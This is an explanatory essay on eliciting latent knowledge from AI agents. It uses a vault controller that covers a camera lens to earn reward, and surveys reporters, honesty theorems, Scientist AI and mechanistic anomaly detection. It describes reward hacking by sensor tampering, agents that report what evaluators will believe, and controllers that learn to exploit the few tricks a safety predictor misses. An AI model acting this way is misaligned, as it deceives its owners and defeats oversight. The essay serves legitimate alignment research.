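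The vault controller's behaviour doesn't settle whether it expects the lens to be covered or whether it expects the diamond to be there. If training produced a controller that forecasts the covered lens, its internals settle the first question, but if the burglary readings trigger the panel directly, nothing settles it. Probably nothing settles the second question in either controller, because the reward never depended on what happened to the diamond. There is still a fact about whether the diamond will be there, which the owner can learn by studying the vault but not from the controller's expectations.

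### An overseer that knows at least as much

In the post Armstrong was commenting on, Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to an agent, and requires an overseer that is at least as well informed as the agent would be under any of them. He therefore doesn't have to decide what the agent really believes.

The overseer, A, is a system that answers questions, and its beliefs are the answers it gives. It can oversee any computation, C, including an agent without a predictor. One reasonable procedure for inferring what C knows might assume a chess program is trying to win, and infer from its moves what it thinks of the position. Another might assume the program is trying to play like a person, and infer what it thinks a person would do. A third might look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output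 0 if that number weren't prime, in this sense it knows that 113327 is prime.

Christiano then has to say what it means to be better informed. He can't require the overseer to be more accurate on every question, because even a badly informed system is sometimes right by luck. Instead, he takes the point of view of a third party, such as the vault's owner. Let 𝔼 stand for her expectations, 𝔼₁ for the overseer's and 𝔼₂ for those that some procedure ascribes to the controller. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the controller's if, for every quantity X within fixed limits and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

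𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)].

Suppose the owner hears that the overseer gives the diamond a 10% chance of surviving, while one interpretation of the controller gives it 90%. If the overseer's beliefs dominate, she should settle on 10%, because what the controller supposedly thinks gives her no reason to depart from the overseer's answer.

No single overseer could do this for computations of every size, so Christiano lets the overseer's resources grow with the complexity of C. In the practical version, the overseer may also use C itself, including a network's weights and training. He calls an overseer *ascription universal* if, for every C, its beliefs dominate those that any reasonable procedure would ascribe to C.

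An overseer of this kind could check the training record, which shows that the panel always put a diamond on camera but gives no evidence that it protected the real one. The overseer wouldn't have to decide whether the vault controller wants a picture and expects the panel to provide one, or wants the diamond safe and expects the panel to protect it. Even if the controller did believe that the panel protects the diamond, the owner would have no reason to trust that belief over the overseer's answer.

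Christiano admits that "reasonable" is the least formal part of his definition. One might object that the definition depends entirely on this word, since someone still has to decide which ascriptions count, just as someone would have to choose among the four criteria for the controller's knowledge. He answers that including too many does little harm. When a reader asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about addition, he replied that one could ascribe any fixed beliefs to it, even beliefs about what would please God. Such beliefs don't make the overseer's task harder. Only beliefs that are accurate because of work the system has done are hard to match. This also makes Armstrong's comment much weaker, because the reversed forecast, on which the controller expects the panel to fail, fits the controller's behaviour but is easy for an overseer to improve on.

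Accurate ascriptions are harder to judge when someone other than the agent supplied the information. Under the situated-automata definition, the controller knows that the diamond will be gone, as long as false alarms are impossible. If that ascription is reasonable, the overseer must know it too. Christiano's informal test is that the ascription mustn't do the "hard work" itself. This ascription seems to fail, because the information about the diamond comes from the list of possible nights. A forecast computed from the choices of a competent goal-conditioned agent seems to pass, because the number comes from the agent's policy. A probe trained on labelled examples falls in between.

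Christiano raises the difficult case of a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. The simulation may determine a great deal about them, but someone would have to work out which atoms make up Alice. He assumes for the sake of discussion that some reasonable procedure does ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to the program, and acknowledges that the boundary is unclear.

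The objection is partly right. His definition requires an outer boundary instead of the one correct ascription. The boundary is easier to set because one can err on the side of including too much. But if it is too wide, it may require an overseer that nobody can build, and if it is too narrow, it may leave out something that the agent can act on and the overseer doesn't know.

The definition also depends on whose expectations 𝔼 describes. If that person has just thought of a random number, the overseer has to know the number too. Christiano considers this a flaw and hopes for a better definition. He also doesn't have a working overseer. His candidates include debates between AI systems before a human judge, with the debaters trained alongside the network they discuss. He doubts that any practical version would be universal without additional mechanisms.

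A universal overseer would only have to match what the controller and the vault's owner know. If neither has any information about what happens to the diamond, the overseer could satisfy the definition and still be unable to tell the owner whether the diamond will be there.

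## Training the agent to answer questions

The owner could still try to ask the controller itself. Engineers would add a reporter to the network and train it on questions that people can already answer, hoping that it will also answer harder ones truthfully. But reporters that work in very different ways can give identical answers during training.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

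Christiano and colleagues begin with the simplest version of this plan. A weak AI operates the SmartVault, so people can follow everything that happens and label it correctly. The reporter learns to reproduce their labels. Training could produce either of two reporters.

The *direct translator* reads the answer from the predictor's internal states and puts it into human terms. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people only ask whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports which of these is true.

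The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage so far, the planned actions and the predicted footage. If a burglar leaves with the diamond while the camera receives a false picture, the human simulator answers that the diamond is still there.

The two reporters give different answers only where a person would be wrong. The training examples contain no such cases, so both reporters have the same loss, and it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find. If people do mislabel some examples, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

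Neither reporter transfers easily to the vault controller. A direct translator needs a state that represents what happens to the diamond, and the controller probably has none. A human simulator needs the footage that a person would judge. In the SmartVault, the predictor supplies that footage, but the vault controller outputs only a command, so the reporter would first have to predict what the camera will show.

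### A reporter that forecasts by itself

A reporter is also a trained network, so it can learn to forecast even if the controller never did. As with a probe, its forecasts may come from its training records rather than from the controller. If the engineers stage burglaries and record whether the diamond is still there after each one, a reporter trained on these records can correctly report to the owner that the diamond will be gone. A reporter attached to a simple switch that lowers the panel when an alarm rings would learn to do the same.

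This matters most when conditions change. Suppose someone replaces the printed panel with the steel shutter that keeps the diamond safe and has a camera behind it, and the controller's sensor readings stay the same:

| Reporter | Source of its answer | Printed panel, diamond stolen | Steel shutter, diamond safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | the network's own state for the diamond | "gone", if there is such a state and it is accurate | "there", on the same condition |
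| Human simulator | what a person would conclude from the screen | "there" | "there" |
| Independent forecaster | records of staged burglaries | "gone" | "gone" |

The independent forecaster is right only as long as the vault resembles the one in the records. ELK is meant for questions that people can't check, and there are no records for those questions.

Its answers could also mislead the owner about the controller. She might conclude that the controller knew the diamond would be lost and lowered the panel anyway, when the controller contained no information about the diamond.

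### Comparing the reporter with a baseline

The engineers can check for this by training two reporters of the same size on the same records, giving one the controller's internal states and the other, the baseline, the raw sensor readings. If the baseline answers new questions just as accurately, the first reporter's success is no reason to credit the controller with knowledge.

The internal states of a controller without memory can't contain information about the night that its inputs lack, because the network computes them from those inputs. For any fact Y and sensor readings x,

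I(Y; h(x)) ≤ I(Y; x),

where h(x) is the internal state and I is mutual information. A large enough baseline with enough records will therefore always catch up. What the internal states can offer is work that the controller has already done. (For a controller with memory, the baseline needs all the earlier readings too.)

Suppose the panel runs on two valves and jams when exactly one of them is open, and all four combinations are equally common. A controller trained on this setup has to detect whether the valves match, so that it can lower the panel when they do and close the door when they don't. A reporter that only compares a weighted sum with a threshold can read this from the controller's internal state and predict every jam. The baseline, which is the same kind of reporter trained on the raw valve readings, reaches only 75%, because no weighted sum of those readings gets more than three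 of the four combinations right. But if the engineers give both reporters an extra layer, the baseline also reaches 100%, so the gap disappears even though the controller hasn't changed.

A gap is therefore good evidence that the controller has computed something relevant to the question. It doesn't show that the controller made a forecast, because the state that distinguishes the valves might only mean "close the door", and the engineers would have to edit that state to find out. A tie is weaker evidence. In the original vault, every staged burglary ends the same way, so both reporters would score 100% on the diamond even if the controller contained a detailed forecast of the theft. The baseline may also score higher, which would suggest that the controller discarded something, such as the reading from a weight sensor under the diamond.

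The Sokoban researchers made this kind of comparison by training probes on the raw board, and probes on the agent's internal states did clearly better. Results for language models have been less encouraging. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested *verbalizers*, language models that receive another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. The baseline was the same kind of model given only the original text. With Llama 3, LIT, the better of two verbalizers, averaged 0.64, the same as the baseline. With Ministral, LIT averaged 0.61 and the baseline 0.68.

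In another experiment, Li and colleagues produced something very close to the independent forecaster. They invented people with made-up tastes and home countries, and taught these facts to the verbalizer but not to the model it was reading. A faithful verbalizer should have found none of these facts, but LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six kinds of fact. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for some of this. But LIT averaged 0.27, compared with 0.24 when the model being read had learned the facts too. When only the model being read had learned such facts, both verbalizers scored zero. Li and colleagues conclude that verbalizers often report their own knowledge instead of the knowledge they are supposed to read.

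*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies the same sort of baseline to models that report on themselves. In one earlier experiment, a model saw example sentences with labels computed from its own internal activity, then had to label new sentences. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the model or better. When Singh and colleagues constructed labels that depended on the model's internal activity but didn't match anything meaningful in the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. They conclude that these experiments failed to demonstrate that models have access to their own states, not that models lack it.

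By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models can learn to describe features inside a language model, and that this ability relies on privileged access to the model's workings. According to Singh and colleagues, such results arise because a model already processes activity in its own format, while any other model has to learn to translate it. They don't think this amounts to introspection in the psychological sense. It would still be useful for ELK, because a reporter built from the agent's own network would have less to learn.

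### What rewarding good answers can guarantee

Engineers could also train the agent to answer questions by rewarding its answers directly. Friedl and colleagues study this in their formal treatment of ELK, where an honest answer is the most probable one under the agent's own model of the world. They distinguish this from a *truthful* answer, which is one that is correct. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make a call that is honest but false.

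Honesty and truthfulness provably coincide for sufficiently capable agents with enough information. Rewarding true answers would then reward honest ones, if an evaluator could always tell which answers were true. In practice, an evaluator such as the vault's owner rewards the answers that match her own best guess.

Suppose she judges from the screen. Whenever the panel covers the lens, she believes the diamond is there, so the answer "there" earns 1 and "gone" earns 0. An agent that can tell when she will be fooled does best to repeat her mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes are learnable in this way, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest. They call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*, a broader version of the human simulator.

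Their impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose the engineers inspect the vault before rewarding each answer, but after training the owner has only the screen. The proof compares two goals:

- give the answer that is most probably true
- give the answer that the evaluator will believe

During training the evaluator is always right, so both goals reward the same answers, and an agent that pursues the second goal looks perfect. Once the owner has to rely on the screen, the agent tells her that the diamond is there. A training method that could return any agent that performs optimally in training could return this one.

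The theorem shows that training isn't guaranteed to produce an honest agent, but it doesn't establish how likely an honest agent is. Real training methods may also favour some agents over others that do equally well, since gradient descent can find some networks more easily than others. Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to exploit this by penalising the human simulator. The theorem also applies only to training based solely on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that feedback based on a network's internal workings might help.

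All of this assumes that the agent has beliefs and that they form a causal model. In an appendix, Friedl and colleagues try not to take sides between philosophers who identify beliefs with internal representations and those who identify them with dispositions to behave. They say that one can understand robustly capable agents as representing the world, implicitly or explicitly. But the choice matters for the vault controller, which may have no beliefs about the diamond if beliefs are representations, and whose behaviour fits several incompatible beliefs if they are dispositions.

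The proof that capable agents must have a causal model also doesn't cover the controller's choice of action. It applies only to decisions that affect the reward without changing anything else the reward depends on, and lowering the panel changes the camera's picture, which determines the reward. Answering a question usually meets this condition, so the proof could apply to an agent that answers well under a very wide range of changed circumstances. But such an agent might have acquired its model by learning to answer, in which case the model needn't have guided its earlier actions.

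If the agent has no model, half of the impossibility result still holds. Two policies can agree throughout training and disagree afterwards, so the engineers could still end up with a controller that tells the owner whatever the screen suggests. But the controller wouldn't be dishonest, because it wouldn't believe anything different from what it said. Feedback based on its internal workings wouldn't help, since there would be no belief to compare with the answer. The engineers could still train it to give true answers where they can check them, but they would be teaching it something new.

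### Asking a language model about itself

Language-model agents already answer questions in words. In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, but never trained them to describe this behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models could still describe it, answering "Risk-seeking" when asked about their predisposition in choosing between two lotteries.

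Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. After they fine-tuned it on risky choices, all of its answers to held-out questions counted as self-aware. When they trained only a minimal addition to a single layer, the share was 85% for another model that had learned to write insecure code, and 56% to 66% for models that had learned to manipulate people into saying a particular word.

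They could produce nearly the same results with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's activity whatever the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes an earlier finding of this kind as a sign that the model's self-knowledge is partly introspective. A simpler explanation is that a constant push towards risk could change both the choice between two lotteries and the answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", without the model observing anything about its own choices. If the model were using a general ability to observe itself, the vectors for risk and insecure code would probably have something in common, but they were almost unrelated.

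A more demanding experiment is harder to explain this way. As Singh and colleagues describe it, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between things such as condos and refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five attributes, and the training examples contained the choices but never the weights. When the models were asked how heavily they weighted each attribute, their answers correlated with the weights behind their choices (r = 0.54 and 0.50). Models without the fine-tuning couldn't guess the weights. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for kinds of choice that this training left out. The reports were therefore informative, though the models may have been recalling stored facts about their preferences instead of observing a decision as they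 made it.

A model's descriptions of itself can also change when further training changes its behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models first on data that makes models behave harmfully, then on data that reverses the effect. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful after the first fine-tuning than before it or after the second.

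However, training a model to describe itself can also change the behaviour it describes. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict how strongly they showed a particular response bias. They became much better at it, but the training also changed the bias, hardly at all in Gemma but so much in Llama that its predictions partly described its behaviour before training. A controller trained to report on its actions would need to be tested again afterwards, because the training might have changed those actions.

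All these models report how they tend to behave. If a model says "I am risk-seeking", we learn which lottery it will choose, but not whether it will win. The vault controller's equivalent would be "I lower the panel during burglaries", which its owner can already see. Even a model that predicts its own behaviour perfectly might only be working out what it would do in a given situation, which doesn't require any idea of what would happen next.

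### When predictions and policy come apart

The owner of a language-model controller could ask it directly what its actions would lead to, and it would be able to answer because it learned to predict text before it learned to act. But its predictions may not match the results of its actions, or it may not use those predictions when choosing actions.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) shows how this happens even when a model predicts its training data perfectly. In one of its examples, an expert trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and always buys or sells accordingly. A model learns from records of the trades that leave out what the expert knew. In these records, every trade makes a profit. If the model trades by imitating the expert, it has to choose at random and loses half the time. Yet it predicts a profit after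 every trade, because in its training data a purchase was evidence that the stock was about to rise.

In a second example, the model is wrong about its own later choices. An agent picks card A or card B three times. Three As always win, any sequence that starts with B wins half the time, and everything else loses. The model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with A win, so the model gives that opening a 25% chance. To turn the model into a player, Douglas and colleagues ask it which card a winner would choose next. Only a third of the recorded winners started with A, so the new player starts with A a third of the time. But every winner who started with A kept picking it, so the new player does too, and its real chance of winning after that opening is 100% rather than 25%.

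Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own games removes the discrepancy. The numbers for the card game are easy to work out:

| Rounds of retraining | Model's forecast after an opening A | Chance that it opens with A | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The forecast improves because the model learns from complete records of its games, including the results. But reward training that adjusts only the model's actions can make an agent much better at winning while leaving its stated forecasts unchanged, or changing them only by accident.

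If a language-model controller has learned through reward to lower the panel, it might tell its owner that the diamond will be stolen, because it has read about burglars and covered cameras. It might equally say that the panel protects the diamond. Neither answer has to be the reason it lowers the panel. The engineers could test this by telling the controller that tonight's panel is blank, while its reward still depends on the camera's picture. If it predicts that the camera won't show a diamond but lowers the panel anyway, its stated forecast probably isn't guiding its choice. The forecast may still be correct, but the owner would have to check it as she would one from a separately trained predictor.

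## Judging actions when the agent has no answer

The owner still has to decide whether to let the controller lower the panel, even if it can't report what will happen. Without needing a forecast inside the controller, she can consult a different system, check whether the action earns its reward for the usual reason, or look at the training episodes that taught the controller to take it.

### Asking a separate predictor

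The engineers could leave the controller unchanged and train a second network to predict the consequences of its commands. Before a command takes effect, this predictor estimates how likely the diamond is to be lost, and the vault blocks the command if the risk is too high.

Yoshua Bengio presented a design for such a predictor, called Scientist AI, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025). His nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build it. He wants it to understand the world without preferring any outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the design, argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and means of acting, and that Scientist AI should have no goals and very limited means.

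Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages:

1. Convert the training text into statements that are certainly true. If a website claims that a diamond is in a vault, the statement records only that the website claimed this on a certain date. Measurements and proofs can appear as plain facts.
2. Train the predictor to estimate how probable any statement is, given all this evidence. When it explains why somebody claimed X, it has to consider "X is true" as one possible cause, so it gets practice at judging facts as well as claims.
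3. Before an action, ask the predictor how much the action would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with abstaining. If the increase is above a threshold, refuse the action and fall back on a safe one.

The comparison in the last stage uses log-odds. If p is the chance of harm after the action and q the chance after abstaining, the increase is

log( p / (1 − p) ) − log( q / (1 − q) ).

Suppose the predictor gives the diamond a 99% chance of being lost if the panel comes down and a 20% chance if the door closes. If abstaining means closing the door, lowering the panel increases the log-odds of loss by about 6.0, and a sensible threshold would block it. But if abstaining means doing nothing, the burglar is just as likely to take the diamond, so the increase is 0 and the threshold allows the panel. To block it, the owner would have to make closing the door the fallback or count covering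 the lens as a harm in itself.

A separate predictor also brings back the original ELK problem, because it may contain the information that the diamond was stolen and still output what a person would believe. Bengio and colleagues address this by wording the two differently. "The owner says that the diamond is there" and "the diamond is there" are separate statements, and the owner can ask about the second. They accept that this solves ELK only in part, since the predictor may hold information that it can't put into sentences. Bengio also can't rule out that the statements will lose their ordinary meaning. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor may leave out information it holds, but its confident answers will be true. If it is uncertain whether an action is harmful, the action should not go ahead.

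The training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions. Engineers can't even choose between saved versions by seeing which one does better after release. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor trained this way is unlikely to end up steering events, because that would take many coordinated underestimates of harm, and very few possible predictors make them. Their theorem states that

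P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is how far training can increase that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a billion. They give arguments that both numbers are small, but no measurements.

As of July 2026, the paper lists requirements for converting the text but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. It also doesn't cover the safety of agents built around the predictor or harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. *AI Safety* (2026) would therefore place the predictor inside a larger system with independent verification and operational controls.

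The vault's owner has most reason to fear honest mistakes. The controller may have become skilled by exploiting regularities that the predictor never learned. Suppose the controller learns that opening a vent fogs the camera's lens, and that the camera's software then repeats its last clear picture. A predictor trained without any record of fogged lenses would forecast an ordinary night.

A low average error rate wouldn't protect her either. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to fool the camera and the predictor detects 990 of them. If the engineers keep training the controller with the predictor in place, those 990 stop earning rewards and the other ten still earn 1. The controller will tend to settle on one of the ten, which the predictor misses. Bengio acknowledges that designers will have to stop agents from exploiting the predictor's weaknesses, and says he has plans for this. Refusing actions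 when the predictor's uncertainty is high would help, but only if that uncertainty is high for fog, which its training data didn't cover.

### Checking for the usual reason

The owner might not need a forecast if she could tell that the controller was succeeding in the same way as before. Paul Christiano proposed a way to check this, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Engineers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. They try to explain how the model's weights and inputs produce this result, then test whether the explanation covers each new case. "Because we trained it to" doesn't count as an explanation, since it would be equally true on a night with tampering.

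The engineers may not know which reasons are good, but they may be able to put an upper limit, ε, on the share of successes with bad causes. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the successes could then be the full set of good reasons. The method flags a new case if at least one such set does not explain it.

Here are two possible training records for the vault:

| Why the camera shows a diamond | Record with almost no tampering | Record with frequent tampering |
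|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 90% |
| The door keeps the burglar out | 9.95% | 1% |
| The panel covers the lens | 0.05% | 9% |

With ε at 0.1%, the method flags the panel in the first record, because the other two reasons account for 99.95% of the successes. It doesn't flag the door, because the reasons without it cover only 90.05%. In the second record, no set without the panel reaches 99.9%, so the panel belongs to the usual reason and the method doesn't flag it. Raising ε to 9% would make the method flag the panel, but also the door.

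The controller's own training looks like the second record, since the controller came to lower the panel in every burglary. The engineers could delete the nights when it did, because the log shows the command, but not nights with a trick they had failed to recognise.

The method doesn't require the agent to contain a forecast, but without one the engineers have more to explain. Christiano's example is a predictor, so the explanation can run from its weights to the predicted picture. The vault controller's network ends with a command, which affects the reward through the panel, the lens and the camera, so the engineers have to explain those separately. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers policies that contain a predictive model, and there the explanation could cover more of the path to the reward.

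The method can also raise false alarms. If nobody attempted a robbery during training, a clever new defence would be as unusual as tampering, and Christiano considers this the more serious kind of false alarm. He tentatively suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, both look normal for the same reason, which is that the diamond is safe. A thief has to deceive each sensor separately, so the diamond's safety can't explain why they agree. He put this idea on hold until there was a better account of what an explanation is.

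Experiments have tested simpler versions of Christiano's idea. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes detectors that compare a model's internal features in testing with those in training and flag large differences. EleutherAI tried many kinds of features and scoring rules on models it had deliberately given quirks. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on all of them. The detectors don't explain why a model scores well, so they test only part of the idea.

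The Alignment Research Center has mostly set the method aside. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. The centre now concentrates on using a network's weights to estimate its average behaviour, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For one simple kind of network, it has an algorithm that does this more efficiently than random sampling, on average over random weights. In the long term, it plans to track the structure that forms during training and use it to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe.

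Such an estimate could reveal rare behaviour. If a controller lowered the panel in one burglary in a million, 10,000 simulated burglaries would have only about a 1% chance of showing it. But somebody would still have to specify that lowering the panel is bad.

Christiano returned to lead the centre in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He still believes explanations will help engineers train models on the *causes* of good results, but says the centre has spent little time on this recently because finding any explanation is probably harder.

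### Tracing an action to its training

If the knowledge lies in the process that selected the policy, the owner can look for it there. In the original vault she only needs the logs, which show that the controller lowered the panel in thousands of burglaries and received a reward each time. If the logs also include readings from a scale under the pedestal, they show that the diamond was gone every time.

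An action is harder to trace to particular training episodes when the controller handles many situations, because thousands of different episodes may have contributed to it. *Training-data attribution* estimates how a model would have differed without a particular training example. A quick way is to check whether the example moved the weights in a direction that makes the action more likely.

Even in the vault, the answer depends on the training rule. These are the changes in the panel's score after a single burglary at the start of training, under the basic rule and with a critic that predicts a return of 0.9:

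| Training episode | Basic rule | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| The controller lowers the panel | +0.05 | +0.005 |
| It closes the door, and the door holds | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| It closes the door, and the door fails | 0 | +0.045 |

Under the basic rule, attribution gives no credit to the burglaries in which the door failed, even though they are why the controller came to prefer the panel. With the critic, those burglaries get nine times as much credit as the ones in which the controller lowered the panel. An investigator who watched only the highest-scoring recordings would see quite different events in the two cases.

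Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because an agent's early experience affects its actions, and therefore its later experience. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu and Wu, 2025) began the study of attribution for this kind of training by considering only the most recent batch of experience.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two questions about a missing episode. One can keep all the later episodes as they were and recompute the policy, which is called *replay*. Or one can let the altered agent go on to collect new experience. Rege proves that in general replay can't answer the second question, even with results for every possible sequence of later episodes. The two answers can even have opposite signs. For example, an agent might try a poor option, get no reward and turn to a better one. Replay suggests that the failure did harm, when in fact it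 sent the agent in the right direction. (This needs a rule under which a reward of 0 changes the policy, as it does with a critic.)

Replay is still nearly right if the training steps are small and no action becomes too rare. The logs can also be enough if the agent affects later episodes only through its actions. In that case, the engineers also need to know its action probabilities and how it updates, and the logged agent must have had some chance of taking any action the altered agent would take. The vault could meet these conditions, because burglars don't respond to the controller's weights.

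Attribution across several rounds of training is still weak. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how removing groups of training samples would affect two simulated robots, then retrained the robots without those samples to check the estimates. On a scale where 1 means the estimates ranked the effects perfectly and 0 means no relation, their method scored 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other. A simpler method scored 0.06 and 0.14. The test covered only two rounds of training. In a simulated spacecraft landing, some samples that looked harmful at first helped in the long run.

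Estimates this rough can still improve training. When Liu and colleagues removed the samples with the worst scores, the agents needed on average 42.8% less new experience to reach the same performance. Many small errors can cancel out when the scores are used to filter samples, but they matter much more to an owner who wants to know why the controller took one particular action.

Even perfect attribution would only show her what happened in training, and someone may have changed the panel since.

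### Requiring a forecast before every action

Engineers still designing the vault could build a controller that must forecast before it acts. For each available command, a *forecaster* would estimate how likely it is that the lens will be covered and that the diamond will be there. A *selector* would then choose a command based only on these forecasts, without access to the sensor readings. The owner could read the forecasts before the command is carried out and stop it.

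This has several drawbacks. Someone has to check what actually happened to the diamond throughout training. The computation also grows quickly, since comparing every sequence of ten commands, with two options at each step, takes 1,024 forecasts. The controller may also lose skills that the forecaster can't represent. Suppose an end-to-end controller learned to time the door by vibrations in the floor, so that the door held in 90% of burglaries instead of 80%. If the forecaster can't distinguish one moment from another, the selector can't use the better timing. An owner who insisted on a 90% chance of keeping the diamond would then reject the door every time and lose the diamond in every burglary.

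The agent's choice also has to depend on the forecasts. Bengio and colleagues require the statements in their predictor's explanations to contribute to its final estimate, but this requirement doesn't cover actions. A language-model agent might state a forecast and then choose without using it. To test this, the engineers could swap the door's forecast with the panel's and leave everything else unchanged. If the choice depends on the forecasts, the agent should switch commands.

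An agent can pass the swap test even if its forecasts are false. If the engineers train the forecaster and the selector together on the camera's reward, the forecaster may learn to output "the diamond will be there" for the panel because that output makes the selector choose the panel. The agent would pass because the forecast did cause the action, but the owner would read a false forecast. The engineers should therefore train the forecaster only on what happened to the lens and the diamond, never on the reward, and compare its forecasts with inspections of the vault. Even then, according to the theorem of Friedl and colleagues, good answers to questions people can check don't guarantee honest answers to questions they can't.
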